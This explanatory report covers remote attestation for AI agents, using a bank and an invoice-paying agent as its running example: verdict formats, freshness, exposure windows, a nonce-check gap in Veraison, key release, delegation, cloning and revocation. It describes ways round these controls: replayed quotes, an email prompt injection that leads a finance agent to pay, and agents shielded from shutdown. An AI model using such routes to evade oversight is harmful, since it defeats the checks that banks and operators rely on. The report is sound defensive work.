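A matching hash shows what an agent was like when the machine measured it. But the bank has to decide whether the invoice agent may send payments now, and for how long. The usual solution is to put a time limit on every verdict. The agent exchanges the verdict for access and has to get a new verdict before the old one expires.

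### One result from nonce to expiry

Suppose the bank and the verifier agree on four limits. The verifier rejects evidence more than 10 seconds old. An attestation result lasts 300 seconds. A payment session may continue for 60 seconds after the bank's last check. The verifier's and bank's clocks may differ by up to 5 seconds. One morning's exchange could go as follows.

1. **08:00:00.** The verifier sends the agent's virtual machine a nonce.
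2. **08:00:02.** The processor signs the evidence, which includes the nonce.
3. **08:00:04.** The verifier appraises the evidence and signs an attestation result that expires at 08:05:04.
4. **08:00:05.** The agent presents the result to the bank's authorisation server, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the verdict, then applies the bank's own rules about this customer. It issues an access token, a credential that the payment service accepts without repeating all these checks. The bank makes the token expire together with the result.
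5. **08:00:06.** The agent opens a session with the payment service and starts sending instructions.
6. **08:05:04.** The result and the token expire. Unless the agent has repeated the exchange with a new nonce, the payment service opens no more sessions, and the last open one ends within 60 seconds.

A good attestation result doesn't authorise any particular payment. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a person approves a mandate for an automated system to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The service that receives the instruction checks the attestation result. It separately checks that the mandate is valid, that the supplier and amount fall within it, and that nobody has used the instruction's identifier before. The service should refuse a replayed instruction even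 if it comes from a machine that passes attestation.

### What the verdict contains

AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA hardware produce evidence in different formats, and a bank shouldn't have to learn each of them. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for verdicts. A verifier can use it to make up to eight claims about an attester, covering the identity of the particular instance, its configuration, the executables in its memory, its file system, its hardware and firmware, the protection of its memory from outsiders, the encryption of its stored secrets, and the sources of its data.

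Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127, and every number belongs to one of four grades. The numbers below −1 are for reasons that the standard doesn't define. The standard values for the "executables" claim show how the grades work:

| Grade | Standard values | Meaning for the "executables" claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | No conclusion: the verifier malfunctioned (−1), had too little evidence (0) or met something it couldn't evaluate (1) |
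| Affirming | 2 to 31 | Only approved files loaded during and after boot (2), or only approved executables loaded during boot (3) |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | Memory holds genuine files with known bugs (32), or files the verifier doesn't recognise (33) |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | Memory holds unacceptable files (96), or the evidence failed its cryptographic check (99) |

Values 2 and 3 are both affirming, but the difference matters for agents. A value of 3 doesn't cover the invoice agent's model, prompt and tools, because they load after boot.

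Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, define a signed message called EAR that carries these claims. The central part of the invoice agent's result might look like this:

```
"iat": 1796371204,
"exp": 1796371504,
"submods": {
  "invoice-agent": {
    "ear_status": "warning",
    "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
      "instance-identity": 2,
      "executables": 2,
      "hardware": 2,
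      "runtime-opaque": 2,
      "sourced-data": 32
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. The overall status is a warning because EAR doesn't allow it to be better than the worst claim, and AR4SI assigns 32, a warning value, to data from unattested sources. The invoice agent reads documents from suppliers whose computers nobody has attested. Any agent that depends on outside documents would receive the same warning from a verifier that assesses this claim, even if the agent's own software was sound. A bank that looked only at the overall status couldn't distinguish such an agent from one running on a processor with a known vulnerability.

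An affirming status can also mislead, because claims are optional and a missing claim doesn't lower the status. Fossati and colleagues give the example of a confidential virtual machine that has an affirming status even though the verifier assessed only the instance's identity. They explain that the verifier may not know the reference values for the customer's software, in which case the relying party has to complete the appraisal. The bank should therefore require an executables claim of 2 and refuse access if the claim is missing.

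EAR requires a time of issue but makes the expiry time optional, and AR4SI doesn't define how a verdict expires. If the verifier leaves out the expiry time, the bank has to set its own maximum age for the verdict and count from the time of issue.

Voit and colleagues call the four grades "trustworthiness tiers", a term that is easy to confuse with risk tiers. A risk tier classifies agents or actions by the harm they could do, while an AR4SI grade records what a verifier concluded about a machine's state. A program that suggests recipes and an agent that controls a power station could both receive affirming grades on every claim. AR4SI also has no grade for an expired result. Sokolov points out that such a result no longer applies, whatever grades it contains.

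The rules described above come from revision 10 of AR4SI and revision 04 of EAR, both from May 2026. The document list of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* working group shows newer revisions of both: revision 11 of AR4SI from 30 October and revision 06 of EAR from 19 November. Both are still drafts, so the values may change.

### Three ways to establish freshness

Evidence is fresh if it still describes the attester's state. For a result to be fresh, Birkholz and colleagues also require that the verifier used its latest policy, endorsements and reference values. They describe three common ways to establish when the evidence or result was produced.

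With **synchronised clocks**, the attester signs the time into its evidence and the verifier checks that

time of appraisal − time of evidence < threshold

The threshold has to allow for the permitted difference between the two clocks. This method needs no preliminary message, and any number of recipients can check the same timestamp. However, many TEEs have no clock of their own and must take the time from the host, which the operator controls. In the morning, the wholesaler could set the host's clock forward to 18:00, collect evidence from the approved agent, then alter the agent and present the evidence that evening with a timestamp that looks right. A timestamp also doesn't reveal when someone reuses evidence within the threshold.

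A **nonce** removes the need for a clock at the attester. The verifier knows that the attester signed the evidence after the nonce went out, and it can time the interval on its own clock. The method costs an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it is waiting for. A nonce dates the signature but not the measurements. A machine can measure its program at midnight, store the value, and sign it at 08:00 with a new nonce. A verifier that trusts the attester to report the age of its measurements can include this age in the check:

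(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of evidence − time of measurement) < threshold

**Epoch identifiers** suit large fleets. A distributor regularly broadcasts a new identifier, attesters include the latest one in their evidence, and verifiers accept evidence with a recent identifier. Only the distributor needs a clock, and a verifier stores the same few identifiers however many agents it serves. Because broadcasts don't reach everyone at once, verifiers usually accept the previous identifier too. If the identifier changes every 60 seconds, evidence can be almost two minutes old and still pass, and a replay within that time goes unnoticed.

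Attackers can also target the broadcasts. An attacker who can forge identifiers can hold every participant in one epoch indefinitely, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as freezing time. Authenticating the broadcasts prevents forgery, and a suitable transport can detect missing or reordered messages. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying the broadcasts to a verifier. The verifier would then accept evidence from a past epoch as fresh, although an intruder may since have taken over the machine that produced it.

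Designers can combine nonces and timestamps. If an attester has a tamper-proof clock that isn't synchronised with the verifier's, one exchange with a nonce can establish the offset between the clocks. After that, timestamps are enough to show that the attester's evidence is fresh.

### A verifier that didn't compare the nonce

A nonce works only if the verifier checks that the one it gets back matches the one it sent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that this check was missing in Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of a verifier. Veraison handles each type of evidence in a separate module called a scheme.

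In an earlier test by Sokolov, a minimal verifier written for the purpose rejected replayed quotes. The new test replaced that verifier with Veraison, again using a software TPM on a single workstation. Three of the TPM's registers held stand-ins for the firmware, boot loader and kernel, and a fourth held a hash of the outcome of an agent's action. Sokolov gave Veraison the TPM's public key and the expected combined value of the registers. Veraison issued a nonce for each session, and the TPM included it in the signed quote.

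An unaltered quote produced an affirming result. Putting a different outcome into the fourth register, or changing one byte of the signed data, produced a contraindicated one. Unlike the earlier verifier, Veraison had no verdict for replays. Its scheme for these quotes, tpm-enacttrust, checked the signature and the register values but ignored the nonce. The surrounding software copied the session's nonce into the finished result, which made it look as if the nonce had been checked.

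Sokolov then read the code of five Veraison schemes. The schemes for AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA and Arm's PSA devices compare the nonces, but both TPM schemes do not. An operator could therefore keep one good TPM quote, alter the machine, and submit the same quote again for as long as the key and the reference values stayed the same.

The fix is one extra line of code in the scheme, which passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy that marks the result contraindicated if that nonce differs from the session's. With both in place, the same quote produced an affirming result in its own session and a contraindicated one when Sokolov replayed it, byte for byte, in a new session.

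The evidence that the unmodified scheme accepts replays is less direct. According to Sokolov's draft on action evidence, the run on that scheme included no replay, so the conclusion comes from reading the scheme's code. Using a software TPM doesn't weaken this conclusion, because the fault is in the verifier.

Sokolov reported the problem to Veraison on 28 June 2026. In July, a contributor proposed a change that passes on the nonce and adds tests for replays, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy that makes the comparison, so anyone who uses these schemes needs to make sure their own policy does.

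In the same test, Veraison set the executables claim for the altered machine to 33, which is only a warning, but gave an overall status of contraindicated. EAR allows the overall status to be worse than the worst individual claim. A bank that read only the individual claims and tolerated warnings would have accepted the altered machine, so it needs to read the overall status too.

### The exposure window

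The exposure window is the longest time an agent can keep its access after its state has ceased to be acceptable. Birkholz and colleagues don't give a formula for it, but one follows from the timed events and thresholds in their appendix. Let

- **A** be the greatest age of the evidence when the verifier appraises it, counted from the measurement,
- **L** be the lifetime of the attestation result,
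- **S** be the longest session that the relying party allows after its last check, and
- **c** be the greatest error between the verifier's clock and the relying party's.

In the worst case, somebody alters the agent immediately after the machine has measured it. The evidence still shows the approved state, and four inequalities limit what follows:

time of appraisal ≤ time of measurement + A

time of expiry ≤ time of appraisal + L

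time of last successful check ≤ time of expiry + c

end of access ≤ time of last successful check + S

Together they give

exposure window ≤ A + L + S + c

With the limits in the invoice example, this is 10 + 300 + 60 + 5 = 375 seconds. Say an intruder alters the agent at 08:00:00, just after the measurement. The verifier appraises the evidence at 08:00:10 and issues a result that expires at 08:05:10. The bank's clock is five seconds slow, so the bank accepts the result until 08:05:15, and a session opened then ends at 08:06:15.

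Changing one limit at a time shows which of them matter:

| Arrangement | A + L + S + c, in seconds | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute result | 10 + 300 + 60 + 5 | 375 seconds |
| The same, with expiry checked at every payment | 10 + 300 + 0 + 5 | 315 seconds |
| The same as the first, with 60-second epochs and the previous identifier accepted | 120 + 300 + 60 + 5 | 485 seconds |
| 24-hour result | 10 + 86,400 + 60 + 5 | 86,475 seconds, or 24 hours, 1 minute and 15 seconds |

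The second row is based on Birkholz and colleagues, who warn that a relying party shouldn't let a session continue once the result behind it is no longer fresh. They suggest checking the expiry time at each operation as well as at connection. With a 24-hour result, such refinements hardly matter, because reducing A, S and c to zero would shorten the bank's window by only 75 seconds. The right value for L depends on the harm an agent could do, which is why tiered schemes set different check-in intervals.

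Veraison's missing comparison is serious because, if the verifier accepts replayed evidence, A in the formula has no upper limit, and neither does the window.

The bound only limits how long an altered agent keeps access. An agent that sends one payment instruction a second could still send 375 of them in that time. The bank therefore also needs a separate limit on the total amount the agent can pay, enforced by software that the agent can't change.

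### Credentials that outlive the result

In the example, the access token expires together with the attestation result. Many authorisation servers would instead give every token a standard lifetime, regardless of what remains of the result. If the agent exchanges its result for a token just before the result expires, the token's lifetime T comes on top:

exposure window ≤ A + L + T + S + c

With a one-hour token, the invoice agent's window grows from 375 seconds to 10 + 300 + 3,600 + 60 + 5 = 3,975 seconds. The verifier's five-minute limit now applies only to when the agent can obtain a token. To restore the 375-second window, the authorisation server has to make the token expire at its usual time or when the attestation result expires, whichever comes first, and refuse to renew it without a new result.

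Certificates can last much longer than tokens. The IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026) covers attestation in certificate requests. The certificate authority sends the machine a nonce with its own expiry time. The machine generates a key pair and evidence that contains the nonce, and the authority checks the evidence for replay before it issues the certificate. This establishes the machine's state when it requested the certificate. Mihalcea warns that such evidence can't guarantee the state for the certificate's whole lifetime, or even for one long connection. If the bank accepted a 90-day certificate as sufficient proof of the agent's state, T would be 90 days.

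### Changes that no measurement records

The formula assumes that the next evidence will reveal the change. If the wholesaler restarts the virtual machine from an altered image, the evidence reveals this because the launch measurement is different. The verifier then refuses to issue a new result, and any access the agent still has ends within the window.

An intruder who exploits a flaw in the running program does not change the launch measurement. Every five minutes the processor signs the same hash with a new nonce and the result is affirming, so the intruder can keep the agent's access indefinitely. The results also stay affirming, and the agent keeps its access, if a hidden instruction in an invoice redirects the model or an outside provider substitutes a different model under the same name. Shortening L from five minutes to ten seconds would not help in any of these cases.

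This also affects the value of A. In the example, the verifier accepts evidence up to 10 seconds old, but a launch measurement made at midnight is eight hours old at 08:00. The bank can treat that measurement as current only if it trusts the TEE to have kept the measured code unchanged since then. For files that the machine measures as it opens them, the relevant age is the time since the file was last opened.

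### Expiry and revocation

An agent loses its access when its attestation result expires or is revoked. With expiry, an agent that doesn't renew in time loses access even if nobody has noticed a problem. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog timer that works this way. It sits in a protected part of a device and forces a reboot if it doesn't regularly receive fresh attestation results. Malware that has taken over the device therefore can't keep control by blocking attestation reports.

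Revocation requires a person or a monitoring system to discover the problem, decide to withdraw the result, and notify every relying party that might accept it. When this works, it can take only seconds, whereas expiry might take 375 seconds. But the wholesaler may not know that an intruder has altered its agent. If the wholesaler made the change, it has no reason to tell the bank.

A network failure has opposite effects on expiry and revocation. An agent that can't reach the verifier can't renew its attestation result, so even an honest agent has to stop paying suppliers once the result expires. If a revocation can't reach the bank, a compromised agent keeps paying. An attacker who can block messages can therefore defeat revocation but can't delay expiry. The bank could refuse payments whenever it can't confirm that a result is still valid, but an outage would then stop honest agents immediately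 instead of after a few minutes.

Short lifetimes also give the verifier more work and make its outages more disruptive. A verifier that serves 10,000 agents with five-minute results has to appraise at least 33 sets of evidence a second, compared with about one every nine seconds for 24-hour results. An hour-long outage would cut off every agent with five-minute results. With 24-hour results, it would cut off about one agent in 24, assuming that expiry times were evenly spread and no agent had renewed early.

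Revocation lists need little traffic when there are few revocations, but the bank has to keep its copy current. It could instead ask the verifier for a new verdict before every payment. Voit and colleagues warn that such live checks may make the verifier appraise the same evidence repeatedly when an agent has many relying parties, and that each relying party has to wait for the answer. A passport-style result avoids both problems until it expires.

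Short-lived results can partly replace revocation. Suppose the verifier's operator learns of a flaw in an approved version of the invoice agent and removes that version's reference value. Agents running that version can then no longer renew. Some may have received a good result just before the removal, but all of them lose access within L + S + c, or 365 seconds, without anyone having to notify a bank.

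Attesters can also report changes as they occur. Voit and colleagues use a draft on subscriptions to attestation events to allow new verdicts when the evidence changes, as well as on a fixed schedule. According to the IETF, this draft was with the RFC Editor for publication in November 2026. A host that controls the network can withhold these reports, so the bank still needs an expiry time. A sensible bank would revoke access when someone finds a problem and rely on expiry for undetected problems, although delivering revocations to every gateway in front of an agent's tools takes additional engineering.

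### Between the check and the payment

The bank checks the agent before letting it act, so the agent's state can change in between, however short the attestation's lifetime. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Mihalcea writes that frequent attestation may shorten this gap but can't entirely remove the risk. Ideally, the relying party could confirm that the attester changes only in ways that an agreed policy permits. Mihalcea knows of no current system that achieves this.

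The problem is worse for agents than for most software. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, observe that many systems change mainly when somebody installs or maintains them. An agent's model, tools and policies may change at any time, including while a connection stays open. Their draft makes two requirements of TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections:

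- Before a high-impact operation, the other party must be able to obtain fresh evidence that is tied to the existing connection. The evidence has to cover both the platform and the agent's own state, such as its approved combination of model, code and policy.
- The exchange should be light, and it shouldn't require the parties to set up the connection again.

Jiang and Wang also want implementations to limit how long evidence stays valid within a session, and to start a new attestation when it expires or when they detect a relevant change. The bank could then let the invoice agent read its balance based on a result valid for five minutes, but ask for new evidence before each payment.

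Their draft expired in May 2026, but its use case is now in Mihalcea's draft, which the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group has adopted. The group's document list dates the latest revision of Mihalcea's draft to 15 September 2026. This draft keeps both requirements but doesn't specify a protocol.

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose a way to exchange attestation evidence or results over a TLS connection that is already open. An exported authenticator is a signed message with which either side of the connection can prove its identity again, and it is valid only for that connection. The proposed extension places the evidence or attestation result inside this message. The bank could then request evidence mid-session, and if the binding between evidence and connection resists relay attacks, the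 wholesaler couldn't answer with evidence prepared for another connection. TLS doesn't define how applications should exchange these messages, so the bank's payment protocol would need a way to carry them. As of September 2026, the proposal was still an individual draft.

The bank would also like to avoid calling the verifier before every payment. Voit and colleagues describe an exchange that combines a recent result with a small amount of new evidence:

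1. The agent's machine already holds a signed result from the verifier.
2. Before a payment, the bank sends a nonce of its own.
3. The machine's attestation hardware signs the nonce, a hash of the existing result and any new evidence.
4. The machine sends the bank this signed bundle along with the full result.
5. The bank checks both signatures, works out how much time passed between the verifier's check and its own, and appraises the new evidence.

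The result gives a thorough appraisal that may be several minutes old, and the new evidence can show a relevant change since then. To use both, the bank has to do a small part of the verifier's job. If a session depends on an unbroken connection and a reboot interrupts that connection, Voit and colleagues would have the bank discard all earlier claims and start again.

If the bank requests new evidence, appraises it and makes the payment within three seconds, a change that the evidence can show will go unnoticed only if it happens during those three seconds. With the five-minute result, that window is 375 seconds. The launch measurement is the same at every request, so this improvement depends on the agent's runtime correctly reporting its current tools, policy and permissions.

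## How can attestation govern each stage of an agent's life?

Checking the invoice agent before each payment governs it only while it is operating. At every stage from registration to retirement, attestation has an effect only if some party withholds something the agent needs, such as a decryption key or a payment account, until the evidence is acceptable.

| Stage | Evidence demanded | Who can refuse | What refusal withholds |
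|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The agent manifest and reference values (nothing is running yet) | The bank, the identity service | Identity |
| Launch | Fresh reports from the processor and GPU, and hashes of the parts that load later | The key broker, the identity service | Keys, the data they decrypt, and the certificate that opens network connections |
| Operation | A current attestation result, with new evidence before a payment | The bank, the accounting database | Payment authority, data |
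| Change | Evidence that matches newly approved reference values | The bank, the verifier | New credentials for the changed agent |
| Delegation | Evidence from the second agent, and a signed grant of limited authority | The invoice agent's runtime, the service at the end of the chain | The delegated authority, data |
| Move or restart | Evidence from the new machine, and proof that the saved state is the latest | The old machine, the key broker | The agent's memory and keys |
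| Suspension | None to suspend, fresh evidence to resume | The bank, the wholesaler, the gateways in front of tools | Network access to tools, payment authority |
| Retirement | Receipts from the gateways, and a record that the keys are gone | The identity service, the key broker | All of the above, permanently |

### Registration

A newly registered agent isn't running, so no hardware can report on it. The bank can review only documents, namely the manifest, the reference values and the register entry. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose that the register entry name the agent's owner, operator, permitted tools, model, memory stores and data sources. It would also state whether the agent may create other agents, and the threshold above which a person must approve its actions. Each agent is in one of four states (registered,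 active, suspended or retired), so an operator can withdraw an agent's access without deleting its record.

If the bank rejects the manifest, the verifier never receives reference values for this agent, and every later check fails. A TEE can also shield an agent from its own operator, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining agents with cryptocurrency. Before launch, the parties must therefore agree on who may shut the agent down.

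### Launch: keys only for approved code

The image of the agent's virtual machine should contain no secrets, because anyone who copied the image would have them too. Mihalcea describes a program that starts in a generic state and fetches its API keys, database passwords and encryption keys only after attestation. A service called a key broker supplies these secrets. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide for security engineers, describes Trustee, an open-source system that combines a key broker, an attestation service that checks the evidence, and a store of reference values.

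For the invoice agent, the exchange could go as follows.

1. The software company encrypts the model weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. It gives the decryption key to the broker, along with a release policy that states what a machine has to prove.
2. The virtual machine starts, creates a temporary key pair and asks the broker for the weights' key.
3. The virtual machine goes through attestation as it would for the bank, with the temporary public key tied to the processor's report and a second report from the GPU. The attestation service checks both.
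4. The broker applies the release policy to the findings. By default, Trustee refuses any client that hasn't presented valid TEE evidence.
5. If the policy allows it, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts the agent.

The wholesaler could protect its accounting records in the same way, with its own key and policy. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the owner of a key on Azure attaches the release policy when creating the key, and the policy applies in addition to the ordinary access rules. Azure's confidential virtual machines also depend on key release to start. Microsoft explains elsewhere that such a machine must present its firmware measurements before it obtains the keys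 that decrypt the state of its virtual TPM.

Somebody who alters the agent still has the encrypted weights but can't read them without the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a scheme in which even the approved program gets no key if somebody starts it with different arguments.

That precision took extra work because Confidential AI runs a version of Kubernetes, software that distributes containers across many machines. The launch measurement there covers a whole machine, including the program that starts containers but not the containers themselves, since nobody knows at launch which ones will run. If the wholesaler ran a test copy of the invoice agent, without the payment ceiling, on the same machine as the approved one, both would present the same launch measurement, and a broker that checked nothing else would give the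 payment key to either. The broker can't rely on the cluster's control software to distinguish them, because the operator could make it mislabel a container. The helper that fetches the secret also starts before the program that will use it, so there is no running program to identify at that point.

### Launch: an identity that depends on the machine's state

Once the broker has released a key, the agent has it in memory and the broker can't take it back. It is better to tie payment authority to short-lived certificates, which the agent has to keep renewing. SPIRE, an open-source identity system, issues such certificates. A central server signs them, and a helper on each machine hands them to programs after using the operating system or container software to identify the program making the request. Before this can happen, the server must establish that the machine can be trusted.

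Keylime, an open-source verifier, can provide one. It uses the machine's TPM to check the boot log and the hashes of files as programs open them. Red Hat's *SPIFFE SPIRE and Keylime software identity based on secure machine state* (2025) presents a plugin that makes a good Keylime verdict a condition for issuing identities:

1. The SPIRE helper gets the machine's identifier from Keylime's own helper and sends it to the SPIRE server.
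2. The server asks Keylime whether it has registered this machine and whether the machine currently passes its policy.
3. If so, the server sends a nonce.
4. The machine's TPM signs a quote that contains the nonce, and the SPIRE helper returns it.
5. The server has Keylime's verifier validate the quote.
6. The server gives the SPIRE helper the certificates it needs to issue identities to programs on this machine.

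Without the quote, a compromised machine could give a healthy machine's identifier. If any step fails, no program on the machine gets a certificate, and services that require a certificate refuse its connections.

The SPIRE helper caches the machine's identity instead of repeating the exchange each time a program asks for a certificate, so the cached identity's lifetime adds to the exposure window, as a token's lifetime does. Red Hat called the plugin experimental, and, like Keylime, it accepts only TPM evidence. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs, and Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that customers typically have only the provider's word that it works correctly. Two IETF drafts would carry richer evidence, one by putting it inside a program's identity token and the other by linking hardware evidence to a SPIRE identity. Segat's *Federating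 Trust Perimeters* (2026) reports that no working group had adopted either.

A bigger difficulty for the bank is that the wholesaler would run the SPIRE server. Two organisations can connect their SPIRE systems, but Segat points out that each then trusts the other's entire domain. The bank would accept any identity the wholesaler's server signed, which brings back the self-report problem. The bank should therefore require the outside verifier's attestation result as well as the certificate.

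### Operation

While the agent works, each service can decide separately whether to refuse it. The bank can stop payments even if the accounting database still serves records, or the database can be the stricter of the two. Mihalcea describes companies that pool sensitive data and check the receiving program before they send anything. The database could run the same check on the invoice agent each morning.

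The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the model, tools and prompt only once, when a request first enters the system, so it would miss a tool replaced halfway through a long task. The invoice agent handles a whole morning's invoices as one task, so it needs checks on a schedule and before each payment.

### Change: who approves the new version?

Suppose the software company replaces the agent's model. The new weights have a new hash, so the manifest no longer matches its reference value. If the wholesaler installs the update first and asks the bank afterwards, the agent can't renew its result and stops paying suppliers within minutes. An orderly update starts with the approval:

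1. The software company publishes the new hashes, along with test results for the new version.
2. The bank reviews the version and signs its manifest.
3. The verifier adds the new reference values and keeps the old ones for a short overlap. The key brokers update their release policies too, since otherwise the new version couldn't read the old one's records.
4. The wholesaler starts the new version, which goes through attestation and gets its own credentials.
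5. The verifier and the brokers delete the old values. If they forget, the wholesaler can go back to the old version and any flaw that the update fixed.

A new prompt or tool goes through the same process, even if it changes none of the agent's decisions. The bank could reasonably accept a kernel patch on the distributor's signature, but it should itself approve changes to the model, prompt, tools and payment rules, because these determine which payments the agent proposes.

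Attestation does not measure some changes, such as a tool the agent picks up while running or a new model behind an outside provider's interface. Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's interface changes or the agent delegates to another agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers signal material changes such as fine-tuning, and that deployers then have the agent attested again. This works only if developers are honest about the changes they make.

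The strictest design puts the measurement into the agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that hashes the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so any modification invalidates the identity. This prevents anyone from swapping the model unnoticed, but every routine update also gives the agent a new identity, and the bank has to work out which old payment history belongs to which new identity.

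### Agents that learn or modify themselves

The approval procedure assumes that each version is finished before it runs. An agent that writes itself a new skill while running changes its own hash, and nobody could have approved the new hash in advance. *Governable Individuals* (2026) states that under continual learning, "the deployed mind is no longer the artefact that was attested". Attesting the agent again after each change keeps the evidence current, but then the agent has no lasting identity to attach its record to.

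The simplest answer is to forbid learning between approvals. That would suit the invoice agent, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to improve with experience.

Another option is to let the agent change, and to reconsider its authority after each change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent that practises with simulated trades. It keeps the same model, name and broker credentials, but updates its memory, its routing logic and a skill for executing orders. It may well have become better at trading, but the earlier tests covered the earlier configuration, so they no longer support a claim that it executes orders reliably. The agent might keep its authority to analyse and simulate, while a person has to approve live trades until an independent evaluation covers the new configuration. Similarly, an invoice agent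 that had taught itself a new way to match invoices with orders could keep proposing payments for a clerk to approve.

In *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a permanent hash covers the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and the limit of its authority. Memory, weights and skills are outside the hash and can change freely, but anything that widens the agent's authority needs an update signed by the operator. A relying party can therefore keep one reference value for years. The scheme depends on a fixed checker that correctly recognises what each proposed action would do, which is hard to build for an agent with open-ended tools. A payment instruction is much easier to check because its amount and recipient are in named fields. Since the operator here is the wholesaler, the bank would also have to require its own signature on any update that widens the agent's authority.

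This approach and the trading agent's solve different problems, and the bank could use both. A fixed limit stops a retrained agent from paying 50,000 euros, but not from paying 9,000 euros on an invoice it has misread.

### Delegation: why a chain of attested agents is not itself attested

Before paying a new supplier, the invoice agent asks a second agent, run by another company, to check the supplier's bank details. The second agent passes part of the question to a third, which searches company registers. Each agent runs in a TEE and checks the attestation evidence of any agent it calls. These checks may not be enough for the bank to trust the final answer.

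Forough and colleagues explain that attestation normally connects one verifier with one attester, so it can't by itself establish trust along a chain of agents. If the first agent has verified the second and the second has verified the third, whether the bank can trust the third depends on what each check established, the terms of the delegation, and whether the second agent had authority to vouch for others. They know of no complete method for combining such claims and call this one of the more basic open problems in the field.

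The chain in the invoice case can fail in several ways. The second agent's hash identifies its code, but unless the bank can read that code, the bank doesn't know what the second agent required of the third. The second agent might have accepted any genuine TEE, whatever program was inside. The checks also happen at different times, so the third agent may have changed since the second one verified it. Even perfect, simultaneous checks would cover only the programs, not the messages that pass between them.

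Surapani and colleagues give an example in which the problem lies in the messages. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had allowed it only to read. The finance agent holds a valid payment credential, so the payment goes through. This could happen even if every program in the chain matched its reference value.

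Narrower credentials would have stopped that payment. Surapani and colleagues point to macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove. The invoice agent could restrict its own token to looking up one supplier within the next ten minutes, then pass on the restricted token. A more recent proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol, chains such tokens together and records where the authority for each step came from. Neither mechanism proves what software the agents are running. The bank could demand evidence from every agent in the chain, tied to a signed record of each delegation, but it would need reference values for programs that belong to companies it has never dealt with.

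### Migration, rollback and cloning

The invoice agent keeps records between sessions, including a list of invoices it has already paid. The launch measurement covers the program but not these records, so attacks are possible even when all the code is genuine.

**Migration** is usually legitimate, as when a cloud provider moves a virtual machine to another server so it can service the first. As Mihalcea describes it, a small trusted component on the destination proves its state to its counterpart on the source, which sends the agent's memory only if the destination meets the agreed policy. In Intel TDX, this component is called MigTD, and its two instances communicate over an attested connection. The moved agent runs on a different chip, so it should go through attestation again rather than rely on a result that describes the old one. The source also has to stop its copy of the agent. *Reinforcing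 Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) treats both duplicate copies and the resending of outdated memory pages during the transfer as attacks on migration.

In a **rollback**, an attacker restores an old state. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that encryption doesn't prevent this, because whoever controls the storage can copy the whole encrypted disk and put it back a week later. The old data and the tags that authenticate it still match, so the TEE accepts them. The invoice agent would restart with last week's list of paid invoices and pay a week's suppliers again, even though every hash was valid. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, stored where the operator can't reset it. The agent writes the counter's value into each saved state and refuses any state whose value is out of date.

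**Cloning** means running several copies at once from the same saved state. If an agent enforces a daily limit of 50,000 euros by adding up its own payments, two copies can together spend 100,000. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) finds 14 of 72 applications built on Intel SGX vulnerable to cloning. Their designers had typically added counters to guard against rollback but had paid less attention to clones. For example, a counter that the program reads only at start-up doesn't reveal that a second copy is already running.

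Clones can confuse the verifier as well. A virtual TPM, unlike a physical one, can be copied along with its machine. Keylime warns that a malicious hypervisor could mix the messages of two copies, so that the verifier attributes one copy's quote to the other. The bank can avoid much of the trouble clones cause by keeping the daily total for each account itself and rejecting a second payment for the same invoice number. These checks work regardless of how many copies are running or what they remember.

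### Suspension: when is a revocation complete?

The bank notices an odd payment and wants the agent's authority withdrawn at once. SPIRE doesn't help much because, as Segat notes, it lets short-lived credentials expire instead of revoking them. The wholesaler's identity server can send out a revocation, but the agent reaches its tools through gateways, programs that check each call against a cached copy of the agent's permissions. The revocation takes effect only when every gateway has updated its copy.

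Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured how far apart those events can be. They divide a revocation into six steps:

- **C0:** the issuer records it.
- **C1:** the sender queues the message.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway installs the refusal and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** no forbidden action takes effect during a stated period afterwards.

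Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on 16 cloud servers. An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four gateways. After each revocation, a test program attempted 225 actions, each of which would write a file or a database row if it succeeded. The researchers checked for these files and rows rather than relying on the gateways' replies. In the fault condition, a firewall rule stopped the second receiver from reaching its four gateways but didn't affect other traffic. They ran 30 rounds, each with a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase, and repeated the experiment on a second set of servers.

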